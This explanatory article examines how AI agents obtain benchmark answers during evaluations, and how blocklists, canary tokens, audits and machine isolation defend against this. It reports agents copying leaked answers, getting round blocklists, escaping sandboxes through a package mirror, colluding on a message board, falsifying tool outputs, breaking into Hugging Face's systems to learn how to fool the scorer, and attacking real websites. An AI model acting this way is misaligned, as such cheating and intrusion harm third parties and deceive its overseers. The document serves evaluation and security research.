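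### Whether agents use what they find

An agent could ignore an answer it comes across, and agents that don't sometimes explain why. In a run that Han and colleagues reprint, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer, then found a copy of Humanity's Last Exam, compared the two answers and chose the one in the dataset. An agent in *Glasseek* opened a dataset page because it might contain the answer, then wrote that the entry "directly gives the answer".

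Such remarks don't prove that what an agent found changed the result. In another *Glasseek* case, an agent was asked when a Kenyan author worked as a probation officer. It decided the question was probably from a benchmark, searched for the exact wording, and found a record with the answer, 1988–96. But it had already found the same dates in independent sources. Pang and colleagues point out that the case shows a deliberate search for the benchmark, but not that the leaked answer produced the correct response.

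To find out whether leaked answers raise accuracy, an evaluator has to block access to them and test again, because the questions whose answers leak may also be easier. Han and colleagues first compared questions with and without a leak. On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Deep Research was about 20 percentage points more accurate on the leaked questions, while on GPQA leaks seemed to make no difference. They then blocked Hugging Face and reran only the leaked questions. Accuracy fell by about 15%, and an effect now appeared for Sonar Deep Research on GPQA as well.

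NIST describes a more direct test, in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, so that a pass was a sign of cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. An impossible task puts unusual pressure on an agent, so these rates shouldn't be read as rates for ordinary tasks. But they suggest that greater capability alone won't make agents more reluctant to use a leaked answer.

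### Whether the score counts it

Many graders check only the end result. Yuan and colleagues do this on principle. Their grader compares the agent's final output with the ground truth and does not monitor the steps, so the agent can choose its own path. This freedom is valuable because there are many good ways to book a venue. But an agent that copies the confirmation code from the data file also gets full marks.

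A developer can check the logs afterwards and correct the score, as Anthropic has done. It published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 when it released the model in February. According to the card's change log, Anthropic lowered two BrowseComp scores on 6 March after improving its method for detecting cheating.

For the best single-agent score, the new method flagged three "unintended solutions" that the old one had missed. Anthropic marked all three wrong without rerunning them, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the multi-agent score, the new method flagged 11 problems. Anthropic blocked more pages, removed the leaks and reran those problems. The agents still solved eight of them, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

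Both scores fell by 0.24 points because each lost three problems. But marking a copied answer wrong penalises the copying, while rerunning the problem estimates what the agents could have done without the leak. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the second score would have fallen by almost 0.9 points. If it had rerun the single agent's three problems, the agent might have solved some of them. Neither method is wrong, but a reader comparing the two scores should know that Anthropic corrected them differently.

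In all these cases, the copied answers counted toward the score until someone checked. Anthropic checked twice and found these cases only the second time. It had made a similar correction in February, when better detection revealed three more cases of cheating on Humanity's Last Exam and the score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%.

### Are such cases too rare to matter?

A correction of 0.24 points would not change anyone's opinion of a model, and several other measurements are just as reassuring. CAISI's reviewers found solution contamination in well under 1% of the runs they checked. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face for whole benchmarks, scores fell modestly, and far less than when they switched off search. An evaluator might reasonably accept a small error.

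The size of the error depends on two quantities:

points gained = (share of runs in which the agent reaches an answer) × (accuracy lost on those runs once the answers are out of reach).

Pang and colleagues tested five open-source search agents on Humanity's Last Exam and found leaks on 3.4% of questions. They counted a run as leaked only if the agent had requested a benchmark-related page and a model confirmed that the returned content matched the question. When they filtered web pages and restricted access to files, accuracy on the leaked questions fell by about 15 points, which implies that leaks had raised the overall score by roughly half a point.

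| Agent | Runs with a leak | Accuracy on those runs, leak open | Accuracy on those runs, leak closed | Fall in overall score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 0.5 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.1 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 0.6 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 2.7 |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 5.1 |

Three of the five agents gained less than a point, as the reassuring view predicts. Agents-A1 gained about fifty times as much as Apodex-mini because it reached answers more than three times as often and depended on them far more, so no single allowance for leaks would be right for both. The effect on IQuest-Coder-V1 was 5.2 points, about as large as on Agents-A1, and in Jain's test of Claude Opus 4.8 the score fell by 14 points.

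Closing the leaks did not change the order of the five agents, which supports the reassuring view. It did change their order relative to a sixth, Glasseeker-9B, which Pang and colleagues built and which scored 61.6% with the safeguards on. Agents-A1 scored 63.4% with the leaks open, ahead of Glasseeker-9B, but fell behind it at 58.3% once they were closed. Pang and colleagues had an interest in that result, but it shows how easily a leak can reverse a ranking when scores are close. Han and colleagues make the same point about Humanity's Last Exam, where OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini by only 2.2%.

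Some of the low figures also come from evaluators who were not relying on hidden locations. Anthropic was already blocking pages and checking logs when it produced its first BrowseComp scores. The 0.24 points are what got past those defences, so they are a poor guide to a benchmark protected only by a hidden location. The figure from Han and colleagues is probably too low because they counted a leak only if the web address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name, which missed copies on blogs, in papers and on other sites. When they limited the agents to pages older than the benchmark, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA dropped, which suggests that newer pages had been helping, although some may have helped legitimately.

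Checking runs one at a time can miss cheating too. DebugML, a research group, built an auditing method called Meerkat to detect violations that are visible only across many runs. It groups similar runs and sends an agent to investigate the suspicious groups. DebugML used it to find widespread cheating by developers on a leading agent benchmark. Superconductor, a software vendor, says the audit found thousands of instances of cheating across at least 28 benchmark submissions. Some instances involved agents searching git history or looking up public answers. These totals combine cheating by developers and by agents, so they can't serve as a rate for either, but they make it unlikely that the problem is confined to a few runs.

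A better reason to play down search-time leaks is that memory may matter more. Pang and colleagues gave BrowseComp questions to GPT-5.5 with no web access and no files, and it answered up to 28% of them correctly. Open models based on a much smaller Qwen model averaged 1.5%. Some of GPT-5.5's answers may have come from leaked test material in its training data and others from wide general knowledge, and the experiment can't separate the two. Either way, an agent that can already guess the answer may use the web only to confirm it, which is not the skill BrowseComp is meant to test, and hiding the answer file better would not prevent this.

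The low rates may not last, either. NIST expects cheating to become a larger threat if more capable models also get better at finding new ways to do it, and the late discovery of the SWE-bench history fault fits that expectation. Superconductor had seen little cheating on its own coding benchmark until it tested Grok 4.5, an xAI model, and found evidence of cheating in 20 of 30 attempts. In one attempt, the agent reasoned that the feature it had to build already existed in the project's main version, found the change that had added it, and copied it.

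## Blocklists, planted markers and audits

An evaluator can accept all this evidence and still defend hiding the answers. Some benchmarks have to let agents search the open web, where nobody can remove every copy of the answers. Hiding them could still be worthwhile if few runs then find them, and if the evaluator catches those runs and corrects the score.

When Anthropic tests its Claude Fable 5.1 model on Humanity's Last Exam with web access, it blocks sites known to discuss the benchmark. Another model, Claude Opus 5, then reads every transcript and flags answers that seem to come from such sites, and Anthropic marks the confirmed cases wrong. The reliability of the score depends on how many of these sites the blocking misses and how many of the answers taken from them the review catches.

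### Blocking known leak sites

A blocklist is a list of web addresses that the agent's tools will not open. In June 2026, Anthropic published the list it had used to test Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam and explained how it worked. A program lowercases each address and each pattern on the list, removes their slashes, and blocks any address that contains a pattern.

That list had 43 patterns. By September, the list for Claude Fable 5.1 had 73 entries, 48 of them new. Six of the new entries are mirrors of Hugging Face, which serve its files from other domains, and seven are addresses of a single web archive. Others are code search engines, a translation service and a tool that converts web pages to plain text. These services can show a blocked page under an address that isn't on the list, though nobody built them to leak benchmarks. Google's translation service, for example, replaces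 the dots in a site's name with hyphens, so a page from "huggingface.co" appears under an address containing "huggingface-co". A few new entries are second addresses for old leaks. The June list blocked one project's code repository on GitHub, and the later list blocks the same project's separate web page.

Blocklists fall behind because anyone can post a new copy of the answers in minutes, while the evaluator has to find it before blocking it. A blocklist also permits every address it doesn't name, the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default. A list of permitted sites is safer. Anthropic switched to one for BioMysteryBench, a test of biological data analysis, and the scores stayed within the noise of earlier ones. But such a list is much harder to write for Humanity's Last Exam because it covers so many subjects.

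An agent may also get around the blocklist without finding a new copy. In internal tests, Anthropic found that a model with a tool for fetching any address could send its own code to public web services, which ran it outside the sandbox and could request any page. Anthropic now limits the tool to addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as those in search results.

The problem is larger for benchmarks built from material that was already popular online. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, on six medical benchmarks, whose questions circulate on forums, in question banks and on exam-preparation sites. On MedMCQA, an older benchmark, the agent retrieved a page that exposed the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions, or about 24%. On the harder MedXpertQA, the share was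 about 1%.

A blocklist that is adequate for one agent may be useless for another. Tongyi Deep Research retrieved exposed answers for under 3% of the questions in the MedQA benchmark, but Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions. According to The Decoder, when Claude Opus 4.6 searched for BrowseComp's answers, its web tool couldn't process the first copy of the encrypted file, but the model found a second copy on Hugging Face and decrypted it.

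A published blocklist also shows where to find the answers. This does not harm an evaluator whose tools enforce the list, but it may help an agent find the answers when someone else tests it without a blocklist. Keeping the list secret, however, would make it harder for outsiders to check the score.

### Canary strings and canary tokens

Evaluators use the word "canary" for two different devices.

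| | Canary string | Canary token |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In the benchmark's own files | In a part of the test environment that an honest agent has no reason to read |
| Who looks for it | Developers filtering their training data | The evaluator checking a run |
| What a match means | The file should stay out of training | The agent reached protected material |
| How it fails | Someone posts a copy without it | The agent gets the answer another way |

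A canary string can also reveal contamination after training, because a model that reproduces the string was probably trained on the marked files. But it doesn't stop an agent from opening a marked file during a test and reading the answer. It also depends on everyone who reposts the files keeping the string, and some people who reposted Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA did not.

In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) propose planting canary tokens, which are hidden random values, in benchmarks of hacking ability, where the skill being tested is also the skill needed to break the test. They argue that these benchmarks rely almost entirely on the agent's willingness to attempt the intended task. Evaluators should instead build stronger barriers and plant the tokens behind them, since no barrier is perfect. If an agent reproduces a token during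 the test, the evaluator should not trust its score.

In the Tidewater task, the author could put a random 128-bit value in a comment in the maintainer's test. Unlike an answer of 06:12, that value in an agent's output would show copying, because an honest agent has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of producing it by luck. Reading the file can then leave a trace, which gives the evaluator a little of what Saltzer and Schroeder wanted from compromise recording.

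The absence of the token proves much less, because an agent can read the whole test and submit only 06:12. The evaluator would then have to search the complete log, where the token should appear in the output of the command that opened the file. That search also fails if the agent runs a program that prints only the line with the expected time. Abdelnabi and colleagues also recommend monitoring file access from outside the agent's environment, which would record the read whether or not the token was printed.

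A token can also cause false alarms. An agent that searches the whole disk for the word "clock" might print the token while honestly looking for the bug, so the author has to put it where ordinary work won't reach. The token must also look like part of the real material, unlike WebForge's decoy codes, which can be recognized as decoys from labels in the same file.

Most importantly, a token covers only the routes its designer thought of. The token in Tidewater's test file would not trigger if the agent downloaded the four-line fix from GitHub. An evaluator also cannot plant tokens in strangers' forum posts, where many of the leaks in medical benchmarks are.

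### Putting a price on cheating

Evaluators can look for routes they haven't thought of by telling an agent to cheat. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite an audit in which agents with such instructions exploited every task on benchmarks including SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. They suggest treating the cost of a successful attack as a rough measure of a benchmark's security. An evaluator might set a budget of $10,000 and consider the environment "effectively secure" if the agent hasn't broken it when the money runs out. If agents can solve the tasks within that budget but can't cheat, the scores are more likely to reflect ability, though the paper describes this as "not a guarantee".

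The measure is useful because it expresses "hard to find" as a number. Suppose an honest repair of Tidewater costs $2 in computing, while listing the machine's folders and reading the test costs one cent. Cheating is then 200 times cheaper than an honest repair, so the unlisted folder fails the check.

A successful attack shows that cheating takes no more effort than the attacker used, but an unsuccessful one shows only that this agent, with these tools and instructions, didn't find a way in. Anthropic had this problem with the computer-use environments it trains its models in. It had tried to break new environments before using them, but with older, less capable models. An audit during the training of Claude Mythos 5.1 found that about half of the environments either rewarded hacking or had accessible shortcuts. Anthropic has since found that weaker models discover more of these shortcuts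 when given much more computing time and suitable prompts. Even so, an estimate of how much effort cheating takes can go out of date with the next model.

Reusing an attack also lowers its cost per task. If finding a loophole that works on all 1,000 tasks of a benchmark costs $10,000, the first run costs $10 a task and later runs cost almost nothing. An expense that would stop a single agent in a single run may be trivial for a company that wants to lead a ranking.

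### From a shortcut to a misleading score

Finding a shortcut does not show that anyone used it, or that using it changed a score. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, built an auditing method called HackDetect that keeps these questions apart. A benchmark misleads, in their account, through a chain of three steps:

1. Expose: the benchmark makes available some information or control that can raise the score in an unintended way.
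2. Exploit: the agent uses it.
3. Mislead: the grader gives credit, and the score overstates the ability that the benchmark claims to measure.

HackDetect examines the saved record of a run, called a trace, along with the benchmark's rules, the submitted work and the grader's output. It first picks out anything that might matter, such as a read of a private file. A language model, GPT-5.5 in most of the audit, then judges these items one at a time. The model can open files from the saved run but can't run commands or use the network, and it must cite the exact event or line behind each finding. A program checks that the cited records exist.

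In one task, the environment contained the expected results of a database operation, which an agent could have returned as its answer. The audited agent never read the results and wrote a real implementation, so HackDetect recorded an exposure without an exploit. A score can also be misleading without an exploit. In a chapter-summary task from WildClawBench, the agent read the chapter and stopped, and the grader gave its empty submission full marks.

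A case from SWE-Bench Pro has all three steps. The task was to add a data-import feature to OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The agent copied the project's public repository, searched its history for the commit (a recorded change to the code) that added the feature, and submitted the files from it. The task had been built from that commit. A commit's hash, the string that names it, is long enough to work as a secret address, but the task's identifier included this one, so the agent could have gone straight to the commit without searching.

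To measure how much a shortcut matters, Shao and colleagues subtract the score an agent gets without it from the score it gets with it:

G = S_exploit − S_intended.

Their simplest example is a test they constructed themselves, in which a program must work out from data which variables cause which others. The data always listed causes before their effects. A program that exploited this order scored 0.639, and one that didn't scored 0.018, so

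G = 0.639 − 0.018 = 0.621.

About 97% of the higher score came from the order of the list.

The five reported gaps range from 0.447 to 1.00, and the largest comes from the empty summary. These are individual cases or selected groups, and G doesn't measure how often agents use a shortcut. If agents used a shortcut with a gap of 0.447 in 3% of runs, the benchmark's overall score would rise by only 1.3 points. The runs compared to calculate G can also be poorly matched. The 0.447 gap comes from Frontier Science, an OpenAI benchmark of research problems, where traces that closely matched a source paper averaged 0.850 and the rest averaged 0.403. Some of that gap may reflect other differences between the two groups of runs.

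### Reading the percentages

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks. Their two headline figures, 67.0% and 66.7%, look alike but count different things.

| Benchmark | What the audit counted | Positive | What a positive means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 traces that passed | 331 (67.0%) | Usually, the agent found the source paper and copied its solution |
| AutoLab | 36 tasks, with one trace each | 24 (66.7%) | The task had a shortcut, which the agent may not have used |
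| SWE-bench Verified | 106 traces chosen as suspicious | 23 (21.7%) | The score depended on a public answer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 130 traces chosen as suspicious | 14 (10.8%) | The score depended on a public answer or a readable hidden file |

The Frontier Science traces came from 960 attempts by two models, so the 331 positives are two-thirds of the passes but about a third of all attempts. The AutoLab figure describes how the benchmark was built and isn't a rate of cheating. For the two SWE-bench rows and three other benchmarks, the researchers audited runs that already looked suspicious, so those figures aren't rates for the benchmarks either. Dividing the total positives by 2,385 would therefore not give a meaningful rate. Five sets of traces had no positives, and four of those came from the researchers' internal tests.

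### What an audit can miss

Some of Anthropic's figures support hiding answers and checking afterwards. Anthropic had a model search training runs for attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside a task's own materials. In one set of environments, it flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of runs for every Claude model compared. Cheating that earned a reward was much rarer, at no more than 0.44% in a large family of coding environments. The figures come from training environments and include only what the reviewing model noticed, but they suggest that many attempts gain nothing.

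Automated reviewers do miss cases, though. On 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science traces, HackDetect caught 29 of 38 copied solutions, a recall of 0.76. Leaks had raised the score of the search agent Agents-A1 by 5.1 points. If the missed cases were like the caught ones, an auditor with that recall would reduce this inflation to about 1.2 points, which could still change a close ranking.

The rate of wrong accusations is harder to judge. Of the 31 traces that HackDetect flagged, 29 were copies, a precision of 0.94. But most of the sample was copies, and HackDetect wrongly flagged two of the only 12 honest solutions. If the same error rates held on a benchmark where 30 runs in 1,000 involved copying, HackDetect would flag about 23 real cases and 162 honest ones. The error rate must be much lower on some benchmarks, since the five sets without positives contained 820 traces. Still, a precision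 measured where copying is common doesn't apply to a benchmark where it is rare. Wang and colleagues report a precision of 100% and a recall of 83.3% for their leak detector on one medical benchmark, where their main experiment found exposed answers for only nine questions.

Some shortcuts also look like good work. In another test that Shao and colleagues constructed, a program stored its results during an untimed warm-up and looked them up during the timed run. Storing results is ordinary programming practice, and the code broke no rule. To spot the shortcut, an auditor would have to know that the warm-up and the timed run used the same inputs. Memorised answers leave even less evidence. In three of the hand-labelled traces, the model seemed to have memorised the answer, and the researchers treated these traces as out of scope.

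An audit also comes after the run, so it can correct a score but can't prevent the leak. The correction may come after publication, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp. Publishing the logs lets outsiders check the audit, but it can leak the answers again, as Han and colleagues warn.

A single audit also can't establish a benchmark's integrity in general. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, point out that whether an agent picks up answers during a test depends on the model, its tools and what is on the web that day. They conclude that evaluators have to certify each run separately and review its transcript, because a benchmark's developers can't promise in advance that other people's runs will be clean. If an agent breaks out of its sandbox, the transcript is no longer enough, since the agent may have been able to alter it.

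## Isolation of the agent from the answers and the grader

Blocklists and audits deal with answers that an agent can already reach. An evaluator can instead use the access control that Saltzer and Schroeder described, so that the agent can't get the answers even if it knows which machine they are on. This satisfies the open-design rule, but it works only if the barrier holds. In July 2026, OpenAI's barriers failed during a test of hacking ability, and its agents broke into another company's systems.

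### One task on three machines

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, argue that benchmarks must be "secure by design" and offer designers a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions. Six concern isolation. The evaluation code should run outside the agent's container or virtual machine, and the agent's file system should not contain reference answers or grading criteria. The evaluator should make tests and scoring scripts read-only, verify them before use, and copy the agent's work out before inspecting it. If the agent and the grader have to share a machine, the operating system should enforce what each may read and write.

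For the Tidewater task, the author could divide the work as follows:

1. The agent works on machine A, which has the old code, the user's report and all the packages the task needs. The machine has no later git history and no internet access.
2. When the agent finishes, the harness copies out the changed source files and discards everything else on the machine.
3. Machine B, which is new, runs the repaired function. It receives a harbour and a date and returns a time, but never receives the expected value.
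4. Machine C holds the expected value, 06:12, and compares it with B's reply. It accepts only a time in hours and minutes, and never runs anything in the reply as code.

Machines B and C have to be separate because the repaired function is the agent's own code. If it ran on the same machine that holds the expected value, it could do what o3 did in METR's test. Under the principle of least privilege, only C gets the answer, because only C's job requires it.

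Isolating the agent from the answers and the grader takes more work than copying a test file into a container. Many software tests examine a program's internal parts instead of a single output, so the benchmark's author would have to rewrite them as inputs and expected results. Installing every package in advance is also difficult when agents can choose their own tools. Evaluators often compromise by running a package mirror, an internal server that fetches public software for the agent. The agent then has no direct internet access, but it can still connect to a machine that does.

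### Eight kinds of flaw

From past cases of cheating, Wang and colleagues derived eight classes of design flaw. Separate machines cure some of them and leave others untouched.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Do separate machines help? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent can change the environment in which the grader runs | Yes |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the solution in its own files or at a public address | Yes for files, but a public copy also requires a closed network |
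| Remote code execution | The grader runs text from the agent as part of its own program | No, because the submission carries the code across |
| Prompt injection | A model acting as judge follows instructions in the agent's answer | No |
| Weak string matching | The grader accepts any response that happens to contain the right characters | No |
| Gaps in scoring logic | A response gets credit without a real check of its content | No |
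| Trust in untrusted output | The grader believes a result that the agent could have written itself | Yes, if the grader works out the result on its own machine |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't need | Partly, by limiting the damage |

Shipping the answers with the test is the flaw most similar to keeping them in a hidden folder. One part of NetArena, a benchmark about managing computer networks, stores all 5,000 of its questions and answers in a file in its public code repository. An agent that can read the repository, or a copy that comes with the harness, can look up each answer without reasoning about networks. Wang and colleagues write that "isolation cannot help" here. That is slightly too strong, since an agent with no copy of the file and no network access couldn't read it during the run, though it might have memorised it in training.

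The flaws can also be more serious in combination. Internet access may be harmless if nothing useful is online, and a readable folder may be harmless if it is empty. But if a task was built from a public project, an agent with internet access may only need to search for the answer.

### What BenchJack found

Checking 30 questions by hand for every new benchmark is slow, so Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent through an audit. The agent, Claude Code in their experiments, first finds where the benchmark keeps its tasks, answers and scoring code, and where a submission enters the grader. It then searches for the eight classes of flaw and writes an attack designed to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks.

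The attack must start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model under test. However, BenchJack reads the benchmark's source code to design the attack. A model under test may never have seen that code, but an evaluator who follows the open-design rule has to assume that it has.

BenchJack produced a working attack for each of the ten benchmarks it audited, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use. On nine of them, the attack got a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, a mixed collection where the attack worked on every task in one part but on fewer than 90% of tasks overall.

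The audit recorded 219 distinct flaws. Most affected either one task or the whole benchmark, and those affecting the whole benchmark did nearly all the damage. In eight of the ten benchmarks, the main flaws included an isolation failure, shipped answers or trust in untrusted output, the three classes that the isolation questions address. The other two benchmarks ran text from the agent as code.

These scores show what an attacker could do, not how often agents do it. A second coding agent then patched each benchmark against the attack BenchJack had found, and almost all the original attacks failed. But when BenchJack audited the patched versions again, it found new attacks, and only four of the patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly vulnerable. Wang and colleagues conclude that flaws such as running the agent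 and grader in one process are "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone".

After up to three rounds of attack and repair, the share of hackable tasks fell below 10% on four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena (a set of tasks on simulated websites), OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro. The share had been nearly 100% on most of them, and it fell to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

A result of zero means only that BenchJack, with Claude Code as both attacker and repairer, found no further attack. A stricter grader may also reject some honest work, which the share of hackable tasks doesn't measure. Still, the contrast between the two groups is good evidence that an evaluator should separate the agent from the grader from the start, because patches added later mostly moved the problem elsewhere.

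### The July 2026 incident

ExploitGym is a benchmark of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a particular vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to obtain a secret string called a flag. In July 2026, OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking so it could measure the most the models could do.

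The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access but could install software through an internal package mirror. From 8 July, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the mirror to reach the internet. They also used the mirror as a message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied private code and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

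OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days of work at the company, for which they took no payment. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and the message board's contents. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. The internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

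### Answers or the scorer?

OpenAI (2026) first explained the attack as an attempt "to obtain test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database". In its later technical report, the company likewise wrote that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host material related to their tasks, and they downloaded private files belonging to CyberGym, another hacking benchmark.

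Wijk and colleagues instead write that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". They had a model classify the stated reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' runs. When asked to choose one main motive for each agent, the model chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

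The two accounts overlap, since most agents expressed both interests. The numbers are also rough because Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the classifications in detail, and they note that the two motives are hard to tell apart. For example, a record of someone else's run might show an agent the solution or how the scorer had treated it.

But the investigators also have an explanation for why the scorer would matter more. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flags themselves, so they had little need to steal them. However, they had read the ExploitGym paper, which led them to believe the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without using the intended vulnerability. So they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

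The agents were mistaken about the grader. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read transcripts, and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had worked out. The agents' false belief kept them from a perfect score. Isolating the stored answers would not have protected this benchmark, because the agents could produce the answers without access to the stored copies.

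The agents' uncertainty about the grader was also a form of obscurity, though an unplanned one. It may have kept some scores down, but it also gave the agents a reason to break into systems where they might find out more. Telling them how the grader worked would have removed that reason but exposed the benchmark completely. Following the open-design rule would instead mean building a grader that does check how the agent got the flag, and that still works when the agent knows about the check.

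Such a grader needs a record that the agent can't alter. Wijk and colleagues found evidence of falsified tool outputs in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all of it in small experiments. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two findings may concern different records. Either way, an evaluator who relies on transcripts should create the record somewhere the agent can't reach, as Abdelnabi and colleagues recommended for file access.

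Nobody knows whether the agents' plans would have raised their scores. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators think an outside process ended the runs, probably before the agents could submit.

### Tasks that could not be solved

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. OpenAI looked at this from the other direction and found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. From those figures,

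(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47,

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a task that some model had solved.

An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible, and the comparison doesn't prove that the unsolved tasks caused the cheating, but the agents' reasoning supports that explanation. The agents had been told to use only the intended vulnerability and that other approaches would fail. Some recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and continued anyway. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

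Isolation can make a task impossible. On 8 May, two months before the incident, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task. The task referred to files on Google Drive, which the agent couldn't open because it had no internet access. The agent spent a long time looking for a workaround and tried unsuccessfully to get online through the package mirror. An evaluator who cuts off network access therefore has to check that an honest agent can still complete the task.

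Solvable tasks give fewer agents a reason to test a barrier, although they don't make it stronger. A benchmark with impossible tasks may also rank models partly by their willingness to cheat.

### Anthropic's search of its own runs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check whether its own models had reached the internet from environments that should have been closed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. The review found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

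All six runs were hacking exercises in which the agent had to retrieve a flag from a fictional company. An outside evaluation company called Irregular had built the environment. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but the environment was connected by mistake. In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real website.

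The connection was already open, so these models didn't have to get past a barrier, as OpenAI's models did. They also weren't looking for a file of answers. The incidents are therefore evidence about how reliably evaluators close a network, more than about how far agents will go to get ground truth.

While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set of runs that its first review had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

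Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, arguing that Claude believed everything it reached was simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. When researchers reran parts of one incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of a similar exercise, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

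Both explanations can be true. Anthropic still believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, but it also describes secure infrastructure as only one of several layers an evaluator needs.

### A bad implementation or a limit of isolation?

One can read these events as the result of a few badly built test environments. In Anthropic's case, testing the connection before the run would have shown that it was open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the industry's problem is poorly controlled test environments, and notes that all four of Anthropic's incidents came from one supplier's evaluations.

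OpenAI's set-up also fell short of the principle. Agents that were supposed to be separate all used the same package mirror, and until early July many of them used the same credentials for it. The company also had warnings. Agents had reached the internet through the mirror in May, and on 27 June staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run but decided that they didn't need to stop it. A week later the mirror failed under the agents' traffic, and investigators discovered that agents had taken control of it. On this reading, the incident is not an argument against isolation, because OpenAI had not fully isolated the agents.

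The incident can also be read as evidence that patching known flaws isn't enough to isolate an agent. OpenAI took the compromised mirror offline, removed the shared credentials, blocked the vulnerable routes and brought up a new copy on 6 July. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw. In BenchJack's second audits, too, the patch stopped the old attack, but a new one took its place. An evaluator can't close a hole that nobody has discovered, and ExploitGym requires models to find such holes. OpenAI concluded that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust".

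The number of agents makes this worse. Suppose each agent has one chance in 1,000 of getting through a barrier, and 10,000 agents try independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%.

A second barrier of the same strength lowers each agent's chance of success to one in a million, provided that getting through one barrier doesn't help with the other. The chance that any agent succeeds is then about 1%. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and they shared what they learned, so a single success could help hundreds of others. One flaw can also defeat both barriers if they depend on the same component.

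The second reading is right that an evaluator can no longer treat one sandbox as proof that a capable agent had no access to the answers, especially in a test of hacking. But the incident doesn't make isolation as weak as hiding the answers. The agents needed flaws unknown to the software's makers to get out, whereas an agent in the Tidewater container can find an unlisted folder with one command. Once someone fixes a flaw in a barrier, the barrier also holds against an agent that knows about that flaw, but a hiding place is useless once agents know about it.

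Both companies have since added layers of protection. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent sets of network controls, and it removed the package mirror from the environment involved. SecurityWeek reports that the new boundaries are meant to stop one compromised workload from opening a path to the internet by itself.

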